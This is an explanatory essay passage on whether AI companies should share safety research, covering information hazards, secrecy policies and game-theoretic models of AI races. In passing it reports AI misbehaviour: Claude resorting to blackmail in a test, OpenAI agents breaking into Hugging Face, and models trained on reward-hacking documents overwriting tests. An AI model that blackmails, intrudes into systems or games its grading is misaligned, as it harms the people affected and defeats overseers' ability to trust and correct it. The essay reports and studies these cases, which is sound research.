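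The essay also cites two anonymous former employees. One, a policy researcher, said that approval had become harder to get over the years, especially for work that described a problem without solving it. The other, who was on the technical staff, said that the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, had mostly been free to publish. OpenAI has since disbanded that team. The same person said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally anyway.

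Two Anthropic researchers, also anonymous, described their company more favourably. One said in late 2023 that its policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. The essay's author got the impression that Anthropic weighed the commercial cost in each case but usually leaned towards publishing. The other researcher said more recently that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" and that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

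All of this comes from people the author happened to reach, and nobody has checked it against company records. Current employees have reasons to defend their employer, and former ones may have left because they were unhappy. Still, Adler's account is specific enough to show that lack of time can't explain every case at OpenAI. Lack of time looks more important at Anthropic, but those accounts come from only two people and may not represent the whole company.

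### Do companies gain by sharing safety work?

There is a good argument that companies should want to give safety research away. If one company's AI causes a disaster, governments may restrict all of them and customers may lose trust in AI altogether. Serious failures are also rare, so a company can't easily show customers that its own system is less likely to fail this way. It therefore loses little by sharing its safety methods with competitors and gains some protection from their mistakes.

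Whether this works depends on the amounts involved. Suppose that sharing a method lowers the chance of a serious accident at a rival by d. The accident would cost the sharing company L in new restrictions and lost trust, but bring it G in customers who leave the rival. Sharing also gives up a commercial advantage worth A and costs w to write up. The company gains from sharing if

d(L − G) > A + w

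For example, if d = 2%, L = $10 billion, G = 0 and w = $1 million, the left side is $200 million, so the company should share the method unless the advantage is worth more than $199 million. If the company would also gain $6 billion of business from the rival after an accident, the benefit of sharing falls to $80 million. Sharing is worth more when several rivals would adopt the method, because it prevents accidents at all of them.

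The formula leaves out the benefits of publishing to everyone else. If the accident would cost the public another $90 billion, preventing 2% of that risk is worth $1.8 billion to people who have no say in the decision. Withholding research can therefore make commercial sense for a company even when publishing it would be much better for society.

If this argument is right, companies will share methods for preventing rare disasters and guard methods whose effects customers notice every day. Gao's account of OpenAI fits this, since the unpublished work there was mostly practical. Many of the public examples also fit, such as the joint warning about models' written reasoning. Anthropic's Constitutional AI doesn't fit, because the company published it even though it shapes the ordinary answers that customers see. The pattern at OpenAI also has other explanations. Practical safety work is more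 likely to contain details that help attackers or to consist of small engineering changes.

A commenter on the closed-door essay used similar reasoning to dispute its claim about reputation. Customers care whether a chatbot embarrasses them, but the risk of human extinction falls on everybody, so a customer has little reason to pay extra for a supplier that reduces it. Any customers who did care should reward a company for publishing its safety work as well as for doing it. The essay's author replied that these two kinds of safety are hard to separate. For example, a model that secretly uses a customer's computers for its own purposes costs that customer money and is also a sign of more serious risks.

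AI companies have less reason to publish bad news than methods, because the whole industry can learn from it but the publisher takes most of the criticism. When Anthropic reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in a test, many news stories criticised Claude, and a commenter complained that the press was punishing the one company open enough to publish such results.

A company can't keep quiet about an accident that everyone knows about, but it can still influence the account. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the incident and removed non-public information. The researchers said their main conclusions survived. Fear of harm to the whole industry evidently did not persuade OpenAI to let others decide how to present the incident.

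### How to tell hoarding from lack of time

The closed-door essay proposes comparing how often companies publish safety papers and other papers over time. This would help, but a count of published papers could easily mislead. Suppose a company finishes 100 safety projects one year and publishes 30. The next year it moves half its safety staff to urgent product work, finishes 50 projects and publishes 15. Its safety papers have halved, which looks like withholding, but it published 30% of its finished projects in both years. If it had finished 100 again and published only 15, its decisions about publishing or its staff's spare time would have changed.

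A proper test therefore needs a list of finished projects, including the unpublished ones, with the date and the reason for each decision. Stated reasons may be convenient excuses, so it would also help to look at behaviour. The explanations lead to different expectations:

| What to look at | If staff lack time | If the company is hoarding | If the work is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished drafts that never come out | Few | Many, on commercially useful or embarrassing topics | Many, on topics open to misuse |
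| A quick way to publish rough notes | Much more appears | Little changes | Little changes |
| A competitor publishes the same method | Less reason to write it up | Less reason to hold it back | Less reason to hold it back |
| A secure way to share with competitors | Staff use it if it's easy | The company keeps valuable methods back | The company may share |

Unpublished drafts are probably the most useful evidence, because the effort of writing can't explain why a company withholds a paper that is already written. By this test, DeepMind's reported six-month embargo is a deliberate restriction, since it applies to papers that researchers want to publish and saves them no work. The embargo may be mild compared with never publishing, but six months is a long time for a team working on the same idea elsewhere.

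Research notes partly test the second row. Anthropic and DeepMind have both used them to publish small or negative results that would probably never have become papers, so the effort of writing a paper was clearly holding some work back. But the companies chose which notes to release, so the notes don't show how much research remains hidden for other reasons.

A company that publishes mostly flattering results about its own models may be suppressing the others, but academics also prefer to write up successes. To tell the difference, researchers would need to compare the company's papers with outside tests of the same models, and with how often academics report failures of their own methods. If the company omitted failures much more often than academics do, that would suggest its approval process was responsible.

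Only someone with access to the companies' internal records could do most of this. The essay suggests that auditors could inspect unpublished safety research under a confidentiality agreement and certify, without revealing the methods, whether a company was sharing enough of it. The auditors would need to be free to report that a company was hoarding research, but Anthropic and OpenAI have been trying to keep some control over what outside evaluators publish.

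## When can publishing safety research make AI more dangerous?

Companies sometimes say that a piece of safety research is too dangerous to publish, and sometimes they are right. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Safety research can create one by showing developers how to make models more capable, or by showing attackers a weakness to exploit. Papers about how AI systems can misbehave may also do harm later, because developers train new models on internet text that includes them.

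### Safety methods that make models more capable

People argue most about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the alignment technique that helped turn language models into chatbots. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, reviewed its effects in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. He thought researchers had to get this basic method working before they could study how it fails or build something better.

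He also thought the harm was small. Imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and somebody would have developed human feedback anyway once it was worth money. He guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He credited human feedback with most of ChatGPT's success and thought the product had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that people were mainly reacting to a free, convenient chat window, which showed them how good the models had already become. By the end of the exchange, Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Both estimates are for the whole product, so the share due to human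 feedback would be smaller.

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) disputed the claim that someone else would soon have done the work anyway. The company argued that few researchers were at the frontier, so an idea that seemed obvious to one of them might go unused for years. It also argued that small early gains compound into large ones.

The compounding argument is weaker than it sounds. Suppose capability C grows in proportion to its current level:

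dC/dt = kC

If capability C grows exponentially at rate k, a discovery that multiplies C by 1 + ε brings every later milestone forward by ln(1 + ε)/k. If capability doubles every year and the discovery adds 5%, that is about 26 days, whether the milestone is two years away or twenty. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, raised this objection in the discussion under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. Conjecture answered that early successes also attract investment and can commit the whole field to one approach, effects the equation leaves out.

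Christiano thought some of the time lost to faster AI progress is regained later. If AI looks a year more advanced today, powerful AI might arrive only six months sooner, because building chips and training people still take time. He also expected safety work to be worth more when dangerous systems are close, since researchers could then study the real problems. If a year of safety work then is worth two years of it now, losing a year now and regaining half a year later breaks even. Even so, he thought faster progress had probably done more harm than good since about the time of GPT-3.

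In the same discussion, he estimated how much harm capability spillover does compared with the good that safety research does. The estimate uses three numbers:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers.
- B is how much they speed up capabilities by accident, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly.
- C is the harm of a month's capability progress divided by the good of a month's safety progress.

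Each month, safety researchers produce one month of safety progress and, as a side effect, A × B months of capability progress. The harm as a share of the benefit is therefore A × B × C. Christiano suggested 1% or 10% for A, depending on how broadly one defines safety research. He suggested 10% for B and 10 for C, but said others in the field seemed to put B closer to 100%, and sometimes closer to 1,000% for good alignment work.

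| | A | B | C | Harm as a share of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, narrow definition of safety research | 1% | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| Christiano, broad definition | 10% | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| Pessimistic about spillover | 10% | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| Very pessimistic about spillover | 10% | 1,000% | 10 | 1,000% |

With the values in the second row, a month of safety research speeds up capabilities by about seven hours, which does as much harm as losing three days of safety progress. Christiano's own final figure was about 1%, partly because capability research is only one of the things that bring dangerous systems closer, along with better chips and more experience with products. With the values in the bottom row, safety research does ten times as much harm as good.

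Nobody has measured B, the average amount a safety project advances capabilities relative to ordinary capability work, and the disagreement is mostly about its size. A few extreme cases can also produce most of an average. If 99 of 100 safety projects have no spillover and one advances capabilities ten times as much as ordinary capability work, B is still 10%. Christiano could then be right about the field as a whole while his critics are right about human feedback.

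Avoiding risky topics also harms safety research. Christiano guessed that ruling out 30% of safety topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as cutting all safety work by 30%, partly because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics and get in each other's way.

*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* adapts the estimate to individual papers. A researcher would have to guess how many people will use the paper for safety and how many for capabilities, how much progress each group will make with it, and how much that progress matters. According to the post, reliable numbers are almost impossible to get.

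### Findings that help attackers

Publishing a weakness can help both people who want to exploit it and people who want to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out how to judge which group gains more. They were responding to the dispute over GPT-2, in which both sides had borrowed their arguments from computer security.

An attacker gains from a paper only if they wouldn't have got the knowledge anyway and are able to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose a hundred people want to misuse a technique. Ten could work it out themselves, and sixty couldn't apply it even with the paper, so publishing it helps the other thirty. If the researchers also release working code, many of the sixty can use it too. If the researchers instead leave out important details, perhaps only five of the thirty will succeed.

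Defenders may also know about the problem already. If they don't, publication helps them only if someone can find a fix and get it to everyone who needs it. This is often easy for software, because a company can correct a fault within weeks and send out the fix automatically. It was much harder in 2003, when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, because the only complete fix was to replace the locks. Instructions for enriching uranium are an extreme case, because they help a country build a bomb but give its neighbours almost no help in surviving an attack.

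Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse was often harder to fix than a software fault, because it exploits people's habits. Criminals had used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software patch can stop people trusting familiar voices. Automatic detection offers limited protection, because an attacker with access to the detector can discard whatever it catches. The largest defenders, such as Facebook, also gain less from publication, because they employ many AI researchers who might well make the same discovery themselves. The paper tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

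Shevlane and Dafoe's test covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out the wider benefits of publishing, so a paper that fails it might still be worth releasing.

They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, all of them publish. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. Christiano used the excuse to defend his work on human feedback. It is reasonable when judging how much difference one person made, but it is a poor basis for a publication norm. His A × B × C estimate doesn't depend on the excuse, because the estimate covers all safety researchers together.

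Under the framework, when to publish a safety finding depends partly on whether the flaw can be fixed. If a researcher finds a way past the safeguards of a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can fix it in one place, so it makes sense to warn the developer privately and then publish. If the model's weights are public, nobody can correct the copies that people have already downloaded. The finding is more like the master-key method, and a long delay may not make it safer to publish.

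### Text that later models learn from

As a language model learns to continue text, it picks up ideas about how different kinds of writers and characters behave, including AI systems. A model trained on thousands of pages about AI systems deceiving their makers might therefore deceive its own makers when it has to act as an AI system.

In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether reading about a bad behaviour makes a model more likely to adopt it. They wrote two sets of artificial documents, one claiming that Claude often games its grading and the other claiming that it doesn't. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. Models trained on the first set gamed their grading more, and those trained on the second did so less. Ordinary follow-up training, of the sort companies use to make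 a model helpful, removed the worst behaviour, such as overwriting the tests in coding tasks, though smaller effects sometimes remained.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

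These experiments are good evidence that text about AI can change how a model behaves, but weaker evidence against publishing safety papers. Both teams added large amounts of artificial text to the training data. Models already train on decades of science fiction, news stories and forum arguments about dangerous AI, so withholding one real paper would probably make very little difference. Developers can also filter papers that humans still need to read out of the training data, or add more text about AI behaving well, which worked very well in the 2026 experiment.

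Models could also learn facts from safety research, such as how a test works or what a monitor looks for. A commenter on *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, a 2022 post, wanted researchers to keep such material offline so that a future AI system couldn't use it against them. The author agreed that keeping sensitive work out of training data took little effort and was worthwhile, but didn't want to make the research much harder to use. An AI system able to exploit the research could probably also trick someone into handing it over. Filters may also miss places where people quote or discuss a paper.

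### Groups that stopped publishing by default

Bostrom welcomed openness about safety techniques, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the theory of alignment, doubted that anyone could tell in advance which ideas were only about safety. MIRI announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that it would keep most of its results internal unless it specifically decided to release them. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to the debate about openness.

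MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about what alignment means, and it used two comparisons to explain why publishing its insights might be dangerous. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower limits instead of single numbers, which shows how large an error could be. It doesn't make computers faster, so a safety idea like that would be harmless to share. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but the people who developed modern image recognition relied on it. MIRI couldn't tell which of the two its own insights would resemble, and it might need years to find out, so it favoured potentially very long delays before publishing.

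MIRI also had a more psychological reason for secrecy. Its researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and they said they thought more freely in closed rooms and at closed retreats. This evidence is self-reported. MIRI added that explaining half-finished ideas took time, and that few outsiders had used its earlier work anyway. It accepted that secrecy would make it harder to work with the few people elsewhere studying the same problems.

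MIRI's secret programmes didn't produce the theory it had hoped for. In 2021 and 2022, it supported the research it had begun in 2017 only on a smaller scale while it looked for more promising plans. According to Abram Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), MIRI then closed the team that worked on the theoretical foundations of AI agents. It now concentrates on communication and policy. None of this shows that secrecy was to blame, since the problem was very hard, but other groups can't learn from failures that stay internal.

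Conjecture published its own policy in 2022. It wanted to prevent leaks of anything that could speed up AI, including the mere fact that the company was interested in a known technique for faster training. Every project was secret, private or public:

- Only people on a written list could know about a secret project.
- Named groups, such as the staff of another safety organisation, could know about a private one.
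- Before a private project became public, every member had to agree, and so did a strong majority of trusted outsiders.

Conjecture also wanted to avoid duplicate projects, which is difficult when staff aren't supposed to know what their colleagues are doing. The company's head, Connor Leahy, therefore acted as a coordinator who knew about everything. A commenter pointed out that he would then have nobody to discuss the whole picture with. The company still had the policy in February 2023. It published some research after the policy came out, including a report on sparse autoencoders.

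In 2024, Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, went much further and asked people to stop publishing ideas about AI altogether. She argued that many more people work on capabilities than on alignment, so almost any useful idea helps capabilities more. She also argued that alignment takes longer because each step has to wait for the one before. She thought trusted researchers should share their work privately, but admitted that they had no good way to do it. She suggested that people keep their ideas to themselves until such a way existed.

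Leo Gao of OpenAI replied that it is very hard to come up with an idea that helps capabilities, because the field already has far more ideas than it can test and the valuable part is knowing which ones work. Speculative forum posts rarely show that, but careful experiments might, so his argument is less reassuring about the best safety papers. Gao also thought that researchers who are afraid to talk about capabilities become afraid to think about them, and understand AI less well as a result. MIRI had noticed the same fear and hoped that secrecy would remove it.

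Another researcher argued that Leake's position depends on whether current alignment work achieves anything. If it doesn't, even a small spillover into capabilities is a reason to stop, but if it does, Leake would need to show that the spillover is large. The researcher could think of very few capability advances that had come from alignment research. Training on human feedback is the obvious example, though people still disagree about how much it advanced capabilities.

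Most researchers didn't take Leake's advice, and company teams, universities and forum users went on publishing. The writer of the post on single papers has since come to agree with Neel Nanda's comment that newcomers greatly overestimate the harm their first papers could do, and that the worry drives some of them out of the field. The writer says that trying never to advance capabilities even slightly had held back their own progress.

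### Delay, partial publication, review and trusted circles

Most researchers who worry about information hazards want something between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Each of the usual compromises makes duplicated work more likely.

Delaying publication gives defenders time to prepare a fix, or researchers time to see where an idea leads, but it also gives other teams time to start the same project. If the chance that another team starts it is a hypothetical 5% a month, the chance of a repeat is 26% over six months and 71% over two years.

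The value of delaying publication depends on how likely others are to make the discovery themselves. If many teams are close to it, a delay makes them duplicate work and protects little, because capability researchers may be close too. If nobody else is close, a delay causes little duplication and keeps the finding longer from people who might use it harmfully, but it also deprives everyone of a safety result they couldn't get otherwise. Delay therefore makes the most sense for findings that few others would reach and that are much more useful for harm than for safety.

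Researchers might publish only part of their work, describing a result but holding back the code, the data or the trained model. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest considering this, since skilled readers gain most from the idea and less skilled ones from the code. They also suggest putting extra effort into defensive tools and releasing those first. But honest researchers need code too, as the people who rebuilt Conjecture's autoencoder experiment and Anthropic's blackmail test found. Partial publication can also lead to duplicated work, because other teams learn that a method works but don't get the means to use it.

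Authors are poor judges of their own work, which weakens all these policies. They may exaggerate its importance or persuade themselves that it is harmless. Outside review helps, but reviewers are busy. A commenter on Conjecture's policy warned that a decision the company expected to take days could take months, and proposed that reviewers agree to answer within a month. Nanda said he would write fewer posts if he had to show each one to a senior researcher first. A reviewer who reads drafts from several groups might notice that two of them are doing the same work, though confidentiality could prevent the reviewer from telling either group.

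Researchers can share more within small, trusted groups than they can publicly. Many such groups already exist informally and pass around draft documents. An outsider can't ask whether a sensitive project has already been done without revealing what it is. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* proposed a central hub to solve this. Anyone could submit a question, a paper or some code, but only approved people could read the sensitive material. Most contributors couldn't search it, so the approved readers would have to spot overlaps and put people in touch.

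The author asked about a dozen people in the field. They thought the hub might be useful if it became popular, but it didn't solve a problem any of them had. There were "zero enthusiastic takers" for coordinating it, and the people knowledgeable and trusted enough to do it were busy with research. The author also expected staff at large organisations to submit only what they would have published anyway. Another researcher suggested a simpler version, a shared workspace that every member could read. This would need less coordination, but each member would know more secrets.

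Members of a circle may also have to keep quiet when speaking up would prevent duplicated work. Conjecture's policy describes an employee who meets someone with an exciting idea closely related to one of the company's secret projects. The employee may ask how far the other person has got, but may not mention the project. If Conjecture has already tried the idea and failed, the other person will go on to try it too.

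Sharing secret research with a larger group prevents more duplication but makes a leak more likely. Conjecture calculated that if each person has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, there is a 74% chance that all the members of a group of 30 will do so. If each person's chance is 95%, the group's chance falls to 21%. Thirty people would be only about 5% of the field's full-time technical staff. For a group of 100, about a sixth of the field, the chance that nobody leaks is only 37%, even if each person is 99% reliable.

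## Does knowing about rivals' progress make developers less careful?

Delays and trusted circles keep dangerous knowledge from outsiders, but sharing can also change how careful developers are, depending on what they share. A safety method helps competitors make their own systems safer. News that a company is close to a breakthrough may instead persuade competitors that they are about to lose and can't spare months for testing.

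Anthropic shared a method when it published Constitutional AI, and revealed progress when it disclosed how much of its research Claude led. Some disclosures do both. If a company explained how it had tested an unreleased model, competitors would learn the testing method and also how good the model was. Research plans have the same problem, and researchers would often need to share them to avoid duplicating work. A team that announces a project on safeguards for AI systems that run biology laboratories also hints that its company expects to build such a system.

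### A race between teams that can cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, which much of the later work extends or disputes. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is c − s. The fastest team wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

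A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows all teams' capabilities. For each condition they found the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

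Suppose that two teams know both capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below s − D. Overtaking is then worth just under s − D to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower cuts corners to win if

s − D > (1 − e)s, or s > D/e

The leader therefore chooses D/e, the highest safety level that gives the follower no reason to overtake, or 1 if D/e is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule. With a lead (D) of 0.3 and enmity (e) of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. With enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.6 and the risk is 40%. If neither team has a lead, the winner takes no precautions.

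When two teams know nothing, each has to guess whether lowering its safety level, s, would change who wins. Lowering s by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of the rival is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between the teams. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of all races that the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when se/µ = 1/2, so each team chooses a safety level of µ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1. If µ is 1, the risk of disaster is 50% at full enmity (e = 1) and zero at an enmity of 0.5.

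The 70% and 40% are for one particular lead, so they aren't directly comparable with these figures. Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

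In every row of the table, safety is highest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows only its own capability c chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), so weak teams take large risks to compensate. When everyone knows both capabilities, two strong teams will also take large risks if they are close in capability, but a leader that can see its rival is far behind can be careful.

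In the middle row, finding out about the rival lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, so the claim in the paper's abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other is too strong. Armstrong and colleagues note this exception themselves, for races where enmity is low and capability matters little.

Developers can't choose complete ignorance, because they can test their own models. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to the no-information case because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Today's developers know much more about what they can build, so in practice they choose between knowing only their own capabilities and knowing their rivals' as well.

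Openness may also change the enmity between teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technology could build trust, and warn that secrecy could hinder agreements. In the bottom row, revealing capabilities raises the risk from 33% to 42% if enmity stays the same. If openness also halved enmity, the risk would fall to 23%.

Sharing could increase the risk by bringing more teams into the race. When teams have no information, and µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is zero with two teams but 60% with five. A published method that also makes AI more capable could do this if it let teams that were far behind become serious competitors.

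### When luck matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the fastest team always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They had states racing for a military technology in mind, but kept the same choice between safety and speed. If k is a team's speed after precautions, the chance that team 1 beats team 2 is

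exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A team that is 0.3 faster wins 57% of the time if m is 1 and 95% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

Luck usually makes the race safer, because a team that cuts corners can no longer be confident of winning. It also affects whether it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities. For one set of values (µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9), Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was safer than private information when m was below about 6, and riskier above that. When capabilities are public, the greatest danger comes from close races. These quickly become less dangerous as luck increases, because both teams can see that cutting safety slightly won't settle the result. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak teams that gamble on catching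 up, and their behaviour changes more slowly as luck increases.

However, openness isn't always much worse in a very decisive race. With the same values but no luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% in both conditions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that luck matters most early in a technology's development and less as researchers learn what works. They point out that physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission at the start of the Second World War, and that American scientists began to hide theirs when a bomb looked achievable. If AI follows this pattern, revealing progress becomes more dangerous as the goal gets closer.

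Their other historical cases give mixed evidence. The United States gave its satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, then launched its own satellite four months later. This fits the idea that a visible, narrow lead speeds up a race.

The United States rushed to build long-range missiles because it wrongly believed it was far behind the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". By 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Accurate information might have prevented much of this build-up.

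Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it. The missile race is also a poor example of cutting corners, because its main danger came from the number of weapons.

### When developers can respond to each other

The teams in both models choose a safety level once, so none of them can promise to be careful as long as the others are. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when companies might keep such a promise. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

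- **High trust:** each company expects the other to be careful.
- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot if both are careful.
- **Low exposure:** a company loses little by being careful when its rival isn't.
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by being careless when its rival is careful.
- **Shared downside:** both do badly if both are careless.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a company gets 8 if both are careful, 0 if only it is careful, 6 if only it is careless and 3 if both are careless. If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, it should be careful when

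8p > 6p + 3(1 − p)

which is true when p is above 60%. A shared safety method that made careful development cheaper might raise the 0 to 2, because a careful company would fall less far behind a careless one. The company would then need to be only 33% confident. But if being careless alone were worth 9 in the original example, the company would be careless even if it trusted its rival completely.

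This analysis suggests that companies should reveal how they behave as well as what they can build, because others have more reason to trust a company when they can see its safety tests. Askell and colleagues recommend opening up in small steps, so that neither side risks much at once. They also recommend joint research, partly because it shows companies who is working on what, which would also help them avoid duplicating work. They don't think companies should reveal everything, and they expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies have made similar progress.

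Askell and colleagues offer an argument, without data on how AI companies respond to each other. Their argument also depends on a real advantage in coming first. They accept that companies sometimes do better by entering a market late and learning from the leader's mistakes, in which case those companies have less reason to cut corners.

In two recent models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, companies can watch each other and react. In the first, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two companies develop AI until each decides to stop for good. Going further brings more profit but also more risk of a disaster that ruins both. If the risk eventually outweighs the gain and each company can immediately see when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If the companies learn this too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

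Faster detection doesn't always help, however. When the companies are only moderately confident that their rival is rational, it can tempt each to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Detection has to become faster still before stopping first is worthwhile again. Drug companies faced a similar temptation to wait once they could count on seeing each other's trial results.

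In the second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can slow down and speed up again. The model assumes that safety knowledge improves at a steady rate and that disaster is possible whenever the most capable AI is ahead of that knowledge. Two companies may be able to keep to the safe pace if each knows that speeding up will make the other start racing immediately.

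This threat is weaker if a company can hide its best models. If the safe pace is half of top speed and models stay secret for six months, a company that secretly works at top speed gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. When the risk is low, the companies can't keep to the safe pace, however quickly a rival would find out. When it is high, they can, however long that would take. In between, they can only if a rival would find out soon enough.

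Revealing progress therefore has almost the opposite effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model to the one it has in a close race in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the older model, a follower that learns it is close behind can only decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that sees its rival break away can respond, which gives the rival a reason not to break away. This result matters for the 2026 proposal that developers slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators embedded in companies could shorten the delay.

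*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people's choices between safe and unsafe development depended on their position in the race and on earlier events in the game. This counts against the hope that developers who learn they are behind will give up and become careful. But the finding comes from exploratory analyses, and the game makes catching up look possible.

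In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models play a game of this kind. A safe move advances a player 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps, so a player two steps behind can catch up in four rounds by playing unsafe while its rival plays safe. Each unsafe move also makes the player more likely to lose everything it has earned. Only the player who makes the unsafe move bears that risk, whereas an AI disaster could ruin both developers.

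### What a cheaper safety method does

If researchers found a cheap way to align most AI systems and explained it to every company, the systems that companies release a few years later could still be just as risky. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains how this could happen, using Robert Trager and colleagues' model of the tradeoff between safety and performance. Making an activity safer can tempt people to take more risks, and competition adds to the temptation.

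Suppose that a system's risk of disaster is 10% for each unit of performance, so a system with a performance of 4 has a 40% risk. A new method halves the risk at any given performance. If companies change nothing else, the risk falls to 20%. If competition pushes them to a performance of 6, it falls only to 30%, and at 8 it is back to 40%.

Companies can't always use up the gain this way. If the most powerful system that anyone can afford to build has a performance of 5, the risk can't rise above 25%. Companies that never cared about safety may already be at that limit, in which case any improvement they adopt lowers the risk. Companies that had been holding back for safety's sake have more room to speed up. Modeling Cooperation concludes that small improvements may achieve little among fairly careful companies, while very large ones reliably help. In the model, a better method can raise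 the risk above its original level, but only under restrictive assumptions that the group thinks are unlikely to hold in practice.

Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a more hopeful result if each unit of safety now reduces speed by only half a unit. The leader with an advantage of 0.3, facing an enemy who would rather risk disaster than lose, can still give up only 0.3 of speed, but this now allows a safety level of 0.6. The risk falls from 70% to 40%, while the leader's speed stays the same.

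In this example, the risk is the same whether or not the follower also has the method. At full enmity the follower is willing to drop all its precautions, and making precautions less time-consuming doesn't speed up a team that takes none. But if the follower invented the method and keeps it secret, the leader's safety level stays at 0.3 and the risk stays at 70%. Sharing lowers the risk here because it gives the method to the leader, which is going to win.

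The two models give different results because they reward speed differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a leader gains nothing by winning more easily, so it spends the whole saving on safety. In the tradeoff model, a more capable system is worth more, so a company may spend some or all of the saving on performance. AI companies earn more from better systems, which makes the tradeoff model more realistic on this point.

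Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds another benefit, since faster safety progress means companies give up less by keeping to the safe pace. Suppose a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and going beyond what is safe brings disaster at a constant rate of 0.3. If safety improves at half the top speed of development, companies that start level can't keep to the safe pace. At 80% they can, though they may still end up racing. At 90%, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. If the danger instead grows gradually as AI moves ahead of safety, even very fast safety progress may not rule racing out.

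### Assumptions that can reverse the results

None of these papers measures how hostile AI companies are or how much luck matters in their race. The percentages follow from assumed values, so they can show how a mechanism works but can't be used to estimate the danger of publishing a particular result. Reasonable changes to the assumptions can also turn a harmful disclosure into a helpful one.

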